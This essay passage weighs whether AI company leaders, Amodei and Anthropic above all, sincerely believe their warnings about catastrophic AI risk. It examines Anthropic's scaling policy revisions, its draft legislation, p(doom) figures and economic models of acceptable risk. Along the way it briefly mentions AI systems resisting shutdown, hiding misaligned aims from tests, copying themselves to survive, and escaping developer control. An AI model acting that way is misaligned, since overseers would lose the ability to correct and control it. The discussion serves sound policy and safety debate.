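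Several executives also held these views before they could profit from them. Altman's 2015 blog post is one example, and Amodei is a stronger one. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion between Amodei, the early AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

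Lovely points out that most heads of Big Tech companies play the danger down, which also counts against the idea that the scare was invented. He also noticed that the executives who did warn became more optimistic as their companies grew. Altman's essay on the coming age of AI named job disruption as the only specific drawback, and Amodei published 14,000 words on how well things might go. Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allows that the executives' views may have changed. If he is right about the pressure, it pushed these men to understate the danger.

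### What early belief cannot show

All this makes it very hard to maintain that the executives invented their fear. But self-interest may still influence how they describe the danger now and what they want done about it. Amodei's views in 2013 do not justify a revenue threshold in a 2025 law. Someone who has believed in a danger for ten years may still, once he owns a company, favor a remedy that his company can accept.

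An executive who makes a self-serving argument may sincerely believe it. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of people the same file from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They assigned one person in each pair to the plaintiff's side and the other to the defendant's, and paid a bonus for accurately guessing what a real judge had awarded. The plaintiffs' guesses were still about $14,500 higher on average. The participants had no reason to deceive the experimenters, yet a role assigned minutes earlier had changed how they read the evidence. An AI executive has had his role for years, works mostly with people who accepted the same reasoning when they joined, and may hold a fortune in shares.

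Alexander's survey evidence doesn't answer this objection, because the researchers judged the danger, not the companies' proposals. Most of them could share Amodei's fear and still think he asks for the wrong laws.

### How far to believe an interested witness

A person's motive for making a claim does not refute it. If a smoke alarm salesman says that the wiring in a kitchen is frayed, the owner can check the wiring. Anyone can likewise examine the published arguments that a very capable AI system might resist being switched off. These arguments are equally good or bad whether Altman or Bengio makes them.

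A speaker's financial interest in a claim matters when the audience cannot check the claim and has to rely on the speaker's word. AI companies often ask for this kind of trust. Altman told Axios in September 2026 to "take our word for it" when he said that OpenAI had far more capable models coming soon.

A hypothetical example shows how much a motive to warn should weaken a listener's trust in a warning. A company announces that its unreleased model is dangerous, and outsiders cannot check. The listener previously thought that 20 of every 100 such models were dangerous. A company with nothing to gain would issue warnings for 90 percent of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 10 percent of the safe ones. That makes 18 correct warnings and 8 false ones, so the chance that a model with a warning is dangerous is 18 in 26, or 69 percent. If warnings bring in some business, and the company issues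 them for 60 percent of the safe models, there are still 18 correct warnings but 48 false ones, and the chance falls to 27 percent.

| Who gives the warning | Warns if the model is dangerous | Warns if it is safe | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Someone who gains a little by warning | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Someone who warns regardless of the facts | 90% | 90% | 20% |
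| Someone who must cancel the product after warning | 50% | 5% | 71% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A motive to warn can make a warning useless as evidence of danger, as in the third row, where the listener's estimate stays the same, but it does not turn the warning into evidence of safety.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and nobody can penalize him for being wrong. A costly signal is an act that requires too great a sacrifice for someone who does not mean it. The last row shows why the difference matters. Few companies would cancel a finished product over a danger they did not believe in, so a warning that comes with a cancellation is persuasive even from an interested party.

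On this scale, Altman's request for a license ranks near the bottom because it committed him to little. Congress had no bill ready, and he could withdraw the idea later, as he more or less did. The executives who signed the extinction statement faced some ridicule. Signatures from three chief executives are weaker evidence than three independent witnesses would be, because the signers had similar interests and had read the same arguments. SB 53 was cheap to comply with, but supporting it hurt Anthropic politically.

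Some employees have risked much more. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

A company can make its warnings more credible without giving up a product by letting outsiders examine what it keeps private. Altman's third proposal to the Senate, independent audits, would do this if the auditors could choose their own tests and publish the results. People would then have less need to guess at his motives.

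## Anthropic's argument that a worried company should build

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, which had promised to be careful. Dario Amodei was its vice president of research until late 2020, when he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left. They started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. The group could have gone to universities or campaigned for regulation, but they set out to build the same kind of model as OpenAI and gave the danger of AI as a reason for doing it.

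Anthropic first set out this responsible-builder argument at length in *Core Views on AI Safety*, in March 2023. The company thought that AI might transform the world within a decade, and that nobody knew how to make a very powerful system behave reliably. It argued that some dangers appear only in the largest models, and that researchers can test some safety methods only on those models, so a serious safety laboratory needs to have one. Training such a model is very expensive, so in practice the laboratory has to find customers, or investors who expect it to have customers.

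Anthropic also described how the plan could fail. It wrote that making AI safe might be easy, hard but manageable, or close to impossible. In the last case, its job would be to gather evidence that safety methods could not prevent a catastrophe, and to warn the world's institutions so that they could stop dangerous AI. To keep that promise, Anthropic's leaders would have to recognize the worst case while their staff, customers and investors all hoped they were wrong.

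### How one careful company could change the others

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". He means that Anthropic would show that responsible practices are possible, and competition would push other companies to adopt them, making the whole industry less dangerous than if Anthropic had never existed. He does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

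This could happen, for example, if Anthropic publishes a safety method and its rivals copy it without paying for the research. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In the post announcing its rewritten safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some other companies had since introduced similar ones. But a safety method can also make a product more attractive. In 2017 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgments about which behavior they preferred, and presented it as safety research. The method made models better behaved, but OpenAI also later used it to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, which helped set off the commercial race.

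Competition for staff is the mechanism Amodei describes most vividly. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice there, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is believable because good researchers are scarce, but he gives no example of a practice that spread this way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but objects that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they influenced the decision.

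Anthropic also publishes its analyses of the risks its models pose so that outsiders can criticize them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 70 pages on the danger that a model might work against its developers. The company argues that severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that its tests have missed, is very unlikely. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes. Few companies volunteer that kind of detail about their own product. Still, Anthropic chooses what to redact, and readers have to trust its account of tests that nobody else ran.

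Finally, the company hopes to influence the law. New York and the European Union, like California with SB 53, now require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic had hoped for more, and planned to use its test results to persuade governments and competitors to act together once a model became dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. It admitted in February 2026 that this had mostly not worked. The tests could not establish whether a model had become that dangerous, and the federal government had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety.

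### Whether the lead is worth the extra speed

Amodei concedes that a leader speeds up the field, and he adds in a footnote that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic could improve its rivals' safety practices from second place, it has less excuse for trying to be first. He thinks Anthropic leads other companies to join two races at once, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, and that even the best current practices are badly inadequate for superintelligence.

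Reasoning alone therefore cannot settle the argument. Suppose Anthropic makes every competitor somewhat more careful but brings very powerful AI forward by two years. Whether people are safer depends on how much the extra care achieves and on what researchers could have learned in those two years. Amodei writes that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", but his claim depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had stayed out of the race, which the record doesn't show.

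OpenAI published a framework for managing catastrophic risks in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic counts both frameworks as successes and probably deserves some of the credit, but governments do too. Britain asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a second summit in Seoul the following May.

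Anthropic's effect on the speed of its rivals is harder to trace. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, saying that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. It was less reluctant later. In March 2024 it advertised Claude 3 as better than its competitors' best models. In February 2025 it released Claude Code, an agent that writes software, and OpenAI and Google released similar tools within four months. Both companies may already have been working on theirs. These tools matter more than most products because AI researchers use them to build AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months.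 Some of them argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 is probably still the best evidence that it will give up money for safety. It had a working product, and a rival released one first. Nobody knew then how much a chatbot would be worth, so the sacrifice looks larger in hindsight. In September 2025 the company stopped selling to Chinese-owned businesses, which an executive told the Financial Times would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That was a real loss, but it did not slow any American company developing frontier AI.

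On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei pointed out that six weeks is a long time when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Amodei could not have known how investors would react, so the rise doesn't make the decision cynical. But it does make the delay hard to count as a sacrifice, at least until it is clear whether Anthropic lost customers or its lead. Looking at the longer record, Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at the expense of its short-term interests and sometimes does not.

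### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was its attempt to say in advance when it would stop building. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and release, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute. PC Gamer's article *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

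The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment but loosened the rules for carrying it out. It allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own also no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) disclosed, with no obvious need to, that it had finished one round of tests three days late.

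As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. That version also narrowed the third level of safeguards, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of outside users. Later that month, it applied the third level to a model for the first time. The reasoning is sensible, but narrowing the safeguards so soon before their first use was discouraging for anyone who hoped the policy would bind the company when it became inconvenient.

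In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot promise to meet the second standard alone. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research. It also said the highest safeguards might be impossible for any single company. According to the research organization RAND, one security standard, meant to stop the most capable government hackers, is "currently not possible". In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

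Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes some promises to delay. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
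| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row describes the race that Anthropic says it fears most. In July the company also made the first two promises harder to trigger. Even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools, that will not qualify a model as highly capable while the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which had proved difficult to define.

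Writing about the February rewrite in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz said that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have stopped believing any laboratory's safety promises. An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. In earlier versions, the company had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

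That defense is right about the text, but it also means that the promise was never meant to hold in a close race with less careful rivals, which was the most likely reason Anthropic would want to break it. Anthropic was candid about the change, announcing the rewrite and explaining its reasons at length. The delay in November shows that it may still pause without having promised to. Yet Amodei calls such steps experiments and not permanent commitments, so nobody outside the company can rely on them, and rivals who once copied the policy can also follow Anthropic in weakening it.

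### Huang, Karpf and the added competitor

At a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's Dario Amodei said. According to Huang, Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, and so expensive that nobody else should. Huang argued that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open, not in a dark room.

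Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he wanted disclosure rules for every developer, including Anthropic. Amodei later called Huang's version an outrageous lie. He is right that he has never asked for a monopoly, and Huang was not neutral, since Amodei supports export controls that cost Nvidia sales in China. But Huang's criticism is partly right, because Anthropic does think the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and much of the evidence for this comes from the company itself. Its risk reports and use of outside evaluators partly address Huang's complaint about developing AI in a "dark room".

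Karpf has a better objection because it doesn't depend on doubting Amodei's sincerity. He argues that Amodei still should not set the pace, since good intentions give way under commercial pressure and he can revise his proposals whenever they get in Anthropic's way. Amodei had offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. He says an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for one of their jobs. He thinks the arrangement would look less like bank supervision than like the relationship between the energy company Enron and the auditor that failed to expose its fraud.

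Amodei can reply that he agrees a law is needed, since his November essay calls for compulsory testing and embedded evaluators. Voluntary evaluators may also be better than none while Congress deliberates. But this reply holds only if Anthropic seeks laws that would let someone overrule it.

A further objection is that companies founded on fear of a rival, as OpenAI and Anthropic were, keep multiplying. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to start another laboratory, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI was in effect an earlier trial of the responsible-builder argument, and Anthropic's founders were among those who found the result unsatisfactory. Anyone dissatisfied with Anthropic can use the same reasoning to start another company. The argument might be sound for the first careful company but much weaker for the fourth, when there are already several to learn from and one more mainly adds to competitive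 pressure.

Anthropic's defenders can say that without the company, its founders would have stayed at OpenAI and made it stronger, or that the race would have been just as fast, with no one setting a better example. The first argument is plausible about the founders, but it doesn't account for the tens of billions of dollars that investors gave Anthropic, not all of which would otherwise have gone to AI. The second repeats the inevitability argument and conflicts with Amodei's concession about speed.

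### What Anthropic asks governments to require of Anthropic

Some warnings give people a reason to support whoever issues them. One way to recognize such a warning is to consider what would happen if the audience believed it and did what the speaker suggests. When Paul Berg and his colleagues warned about recombinant DNA, people who believed them stopped experiments that Berg's group itself wanted to do. When a company warns that AI is dangerous and concludes that a careful company should lead, people who believe it have a reason to invest in that company or work there. A speaker can make such a warning less self-serving by asking for a rule that would protect everyone even if the speaker turned out to be careless.

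Anthropic made three sets of proposals in 2026 that can be judged this way. The first came in June, when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. That month the company also urged Congress not to override state AI laws without a rigorous federal law in their place (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The second was a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms, and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) compares them with a rival bill already before Congress. The third was Amodei's November essay.

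| Proposal | Who tests the models | Who could stop one | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| June essay | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects | The government, for unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research | Keep them unless Congress passes a rigorous law |
| October draft bill | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom the companies may pay | A federal court, if the government shows an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Override those on frontier AI |
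| November essay | The government or licensed outsiders | The testing system, which could block both releases and training inside the company | Let states go further in most areas |

The June proposal does well on this test, because a government that distrusted Anthropic could have kept its model off the market. The October draft does badly, because the court would have had to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, but Hashim notes that the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. State courts and legislatures would also have lost the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk. He concludes that the bill arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, though he credits it with good provisions on security and on models that escape their developer's control. Karpf had predicted a month earlier that Anthropic's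 proposals would favor Anthropic, and the draft is the strongest evidence for his view.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represented the framework the company had been advocating since June, which is hard to reconcile with the two rows of the table. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, was more conciliatory, admitting that the wording on state laws was imprecise and promising to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his explanation that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legislative language. Fear of the government may also explain some of the gap. Hashim describes a company trying to protect itself after a capricious administration had targeted it. Such a company might sincerely want strong rules and still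 fear the people who would enforce them.

The November essay reversed much of the draft. Amodei now wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and he said that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause. He also proposed making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. That rule would hurt the leading company most, because its newest model is the most useful for research. Anthropic itself has agreed to wait 14 days. The shorter period makes sense if a company that waits alone falls behind, but it leaves the rest of the wait to a law that Congress has not passed. Lawmakers will learn more from Anthropic's next draft bill than from the essay, especially if the bill lets a regulator stop one of Anthropic's own models over the company's objection.

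## Amodei's 25 percent and what a stated probability commits him to

Dario Amodei has publicly stated a probability at least twice. He cannot take it back, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy and has done so several times. Critics read the number as an admission that his company is gambling with everyone's life, so it matters what he was estimating and what someone who believes such a number should do about it.

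### What Amodei was estimating

In October 2023 Amodei said on the Logan Bartlett Show, a technology podcast, that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be between 10 and 25 percent. IBTimes UK quotes him as including in that estimate a fault in the model itself, misuse by people, organizations or nations, and conflict the technology provokes among them. He put the chance that "everything goes fine" at 75 to 90 percent.

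A catastrophe on that scale might be extinction, but it might also be a war or an epidemic that most people survive. Journalists soon dropped the distinction. Blaze Media wrote in the headline of *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* that Amodei had admitted to "a one in four chance of destroying humanity". NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) described a one-in-four chance of "wiping out humanity", and IBTimes UK wrote of AI "destroying the world". All three articles quoted his milder words further down.

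At an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). He said he really hated the term, but gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". He did not define "badly", so news outlets supplied their own meanings. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which turned his answer back into odds of extinction. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* listed misuse and threats to "societal systems" alongside existential risks. Windows Central connected the figure with job losses, but also wrote of AI "dooming us all".

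Since 25 percent was already the top of his earlier range, Amodei's second answer doesn't show that he had become more worried. The two chances he gave add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for a merely disappointing future and suggests that he was speaking loosely. In both answers, he gave no date and didn't say how much of the probability was for extinction. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so his 25 percent must be partly a forecast of how they will behave, and it should fall if they behave better.

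### Other leaders' numbers, and the leaders without one

Elon Musk has put his figure as high as 20 percent. In July 2025, after his company released Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Some of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos also gave curiosity as their reason for staying. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told a podcast that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates from several prominent people but gave no number for Pichai or for Sam Altman, who said only that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

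Leaders who decline to give a number have a decent excuse. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The guesses can also be inconsistent. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers, and the typical answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified that the outcome would be caused by people losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10 percent (Fortune, 2026). Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first.

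Still, a rough number is more useful to the public than "pretty high", because it is much easier to hold an executive to a number. People can ask someone who says 25 percent why he does not say 5, and two years later they can ask what has changed.

### Expected deaths and the difference one company makes

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 10 percent chance of extinction amounts to 820 million expected deaths. That figure is an average across a 90 percent chance that nobody dies and a 10 percent chance that everyone does. If Amodei's 25 percent referred only to extinction, the figure would be just over two billion.

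These numbers are large, but they do not settle whether Anthropic should stop, because the danger would remain without the company. Amodei could truthfully tell an interviewer "25 percent" whether Anthropic's work lowers the risk or raises it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 25 percent if Anthropic builds. If the risk would be 26 percent without Anthropic, because less careful companies would lead the field, building saves 82 million expected lives. If it would be 24 percent, because the race would be slower, building adds 82 million expected deaths.

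Anthropic's defense depends on this difference, its marginal risk, which nobody can work out from the 25 percent figure. Amodei thinks his company lowers the overall risk, but he does not say by how much.

Someone can be unsure how large a risk is and still know that something lowers it. A doctor may not know whether a patient's chance of a heart attack is 10 or 25 percent, yet be confident that a drug reduces it, because trials have compared thousands of people who took the drug with thousands who did not. Amodei has no such trial, so he must reason about how rivals respond well enough to distinguish a slight improvement from a slight deterioration, since even a tenth of a percentage point amounts to 8.2 million expected lives.

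### How much danger the benefits could justify

The arithmetic so far includes only deaths, but people want AI for its possible benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs those benefits against the risk of death. He imagines a society that can run advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The society has to choose when to switch the AI off and live on what it has gained.

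It should continue as long as another year's growth is worth more than another year's risk. The two balance when

v(c) = g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The formula for v(c) is u(c)/(c·u′(c)), where u(c) is the satisfaction from a year at consumption level c, and u′(c) is the extra satisfaction from a little more consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v starts at roughly 6. With 10 percent growth and 1 percent risk, g/δ is 10, which is greater than v, so the society should switch the AI on. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their satisfaction and they have more to lose by dying, so v rises, and the society should stop when v reaches 10.

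How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If γ is 2 or more, satisfaction can't rise above a fixed ceiling.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Best time to run the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
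|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1) | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ drops to 5. This is below 6, so the society should never switch the AI on, even if γ is 1. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only as illustrations, but they show how sensitive the decision is to the yearly risk. A difference of one percentage point can change the best choice from running the AI for forty years to never switching it on.

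Longer life can justify far more risk than greater wealth can. Jones found that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4 percent to 25 percent or more, according to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The gain then comes in years of life, which are also what people stand to lose. Amodei's case for AI relies heavily on such gains. He wrote in September 2026 that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, even fairly cautious people might accept his 25 percent. But Jones pointed out that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. In his model, society rather than a company chooses how much risk to accept.

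In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) defends much larger gambles. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He calculates that they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone therefore lengthens the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

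*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist, so it leaves out the later generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom does not conclude that people should accept a 97 percent risk, and in a note to an online copy he cautioned that anyone choosing a timeline would also have to weigh other important factors. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for speeding up, which he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Jack Clark of Anthropic was more receptive. In his newsletter, he summarized the paper as a case for going ahead, in which a pause near the end might make sense but would be risky (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*).

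### What a delay costs and what it buys

Even someone who accepts Bostrom's gamble need not take it right away. In his fuller models, safety research gradually lowers the danger while people go on dying of other causes, and the best delay is typically less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is almost no progress, waiting achieves little.

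By a rough calculation, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify delaying superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. On the very generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths, about 0.76 percent of the world's population. The delay would still save lives overall if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. So on his own view, the medical benefits of AI are no reason to hurry, and he has asked the industry to slow down.

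How much a delay helps depends on how much safety researchers learn in the meantime. The economist Li Gan modeled this for a single laboratory in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The paper distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and does not change the second, unless researchers use the time to reduce both.

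In Gan's scenario the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken anyway. Computing power quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety. The probability of losing control of AI is 8 percent under this plan, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service. These numbers illustrate what a delay might achieve if the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are roughly right, but nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

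### The limit for a nuclear reactor

Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of prompt death that people living near a plant face from all other accidents. That is about one chance in two million a year for an average person. A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, the low end of what Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has estimated, is about 1 percent a year for everyone alive, or some 20,000 times the reactor goal.

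The comparison is unfair in two ways. Engineers can calculate a reactor's risk from the failure records of pumps and valves, whereas Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgment. AI might also bring benefits that a power station cannot, such as a cure for cancer, so people might reasonably accept more danger from it. But the gap is enormous, and would remain so under some proposals meant to restrain the companies. The AI Futures Project suggests capping the existential risk from each frontier company at, for example, 1 percent per month, as judged by outside assessors. That cap would allow a single company about an 11 percent risk of existential catastrophe over a year.

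A utility cannot get a license by showing that somebody else would otherwise build a worse reactor, because the regulator can reject that reactor too. Anthropic's argument from marginal risk has force only while no authority can stop all the AI companies at once, so anyone who relies on it has a strong reason to want such an authority.

### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* makes a moral claim in its headline. Other critics make the psychological claim that executives must not believe their own warnings, because they would stop if they did. The psychological claim is weaker, because a sincere person may continue because he expects rivals to carry on without him, or because he thinks the likely benefits are worth the risk, as someone persuaded by Bostrom might. Musk's wish to be there to see it happen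 is a third reason.

The first two reasons each create an obligation. An executive who says he continues only because of the race implies that he would prefer everyone to slow down. He should therefore welcome a rule that binds both him and his rivals, and people are entitled to doubt him if he fights such a rule when a legislature is ready to pass it. An executive who justifies the work by its benefits would go ahead even without a rival, so he cannot blame competition and has to defend the gamble itself to the people who would die if it failed. Amodei has taken on both obligations, because he writes in a single sentence that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the technology has great benefits.

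### What he owes the people at risk

A consequentialist would tell Anthropic to stop if stopping would make the world better overall. That depends on how much risk Anthropic adds and what benefits would be lost if it stopped, so the 25 percent alone does not settle the question.

A rights-based view starts from the person who bears the risk, but it cannot forbid every risk, since that would rule out ordinary activities such as driving. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, and nearly all of them gain from the roads. With frontier AI, a few companies endanger billions of people who pose no comparable threat to them. Those people might still gain a great deal from AI, but on Hansson's view the companies would have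 to make the arrangement fair, for instance by sharing the benefits and letting the public set limits. Compensation makes many ordinary risks tolerable, but it would be impossible after an extinction because nobody would be alive to receive it.

Marginal risk matters on this view as well. If Anthropic reduces the danger from 26 percent to 25, everyone is slightly safer, and it is hard to name anyone the company has wronged. But a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would improve the patient's chances. Bostrom compares developing AI to surgery that the patient chooses, whereas the decision is actually being made by the developer, which earns money if the work goes ahead.

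Someone who states a probability like Amodei's might owe the public any of five things, and the two views support them to different degrees.

| Possible commitment | If only results count | If people have rights against being put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop building | Only if stopping does more good than continuing | Yes, unless the risk is part of a fair arrangement |
| Name the conditions for stopping | Usually, because a public condition is harder to ignore when money is at stake | Yes, because people in danger should know what would end it |
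| Explain the estimate | Yes, so that others can find mistakes in it | Yes, because people in danger deserve reasons |
| Spend on safety in proportion | Yes, until the money would do more good elsewhere | Yes, but spending does not buy permission |
| Back binding rules | Yes, if the rules reduce the total danger | Yes, because companies should not set the limits alone |

Amodei can reject the first commitment by arguing about consequences. Either way, he has reason to explain his estimate, and he has done little of that. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A short explanation would be useful if it included how much of the 25 percent is loss of control and how much is misuse, what period the estimate covers, and what the figure would be if Anthropic closed.

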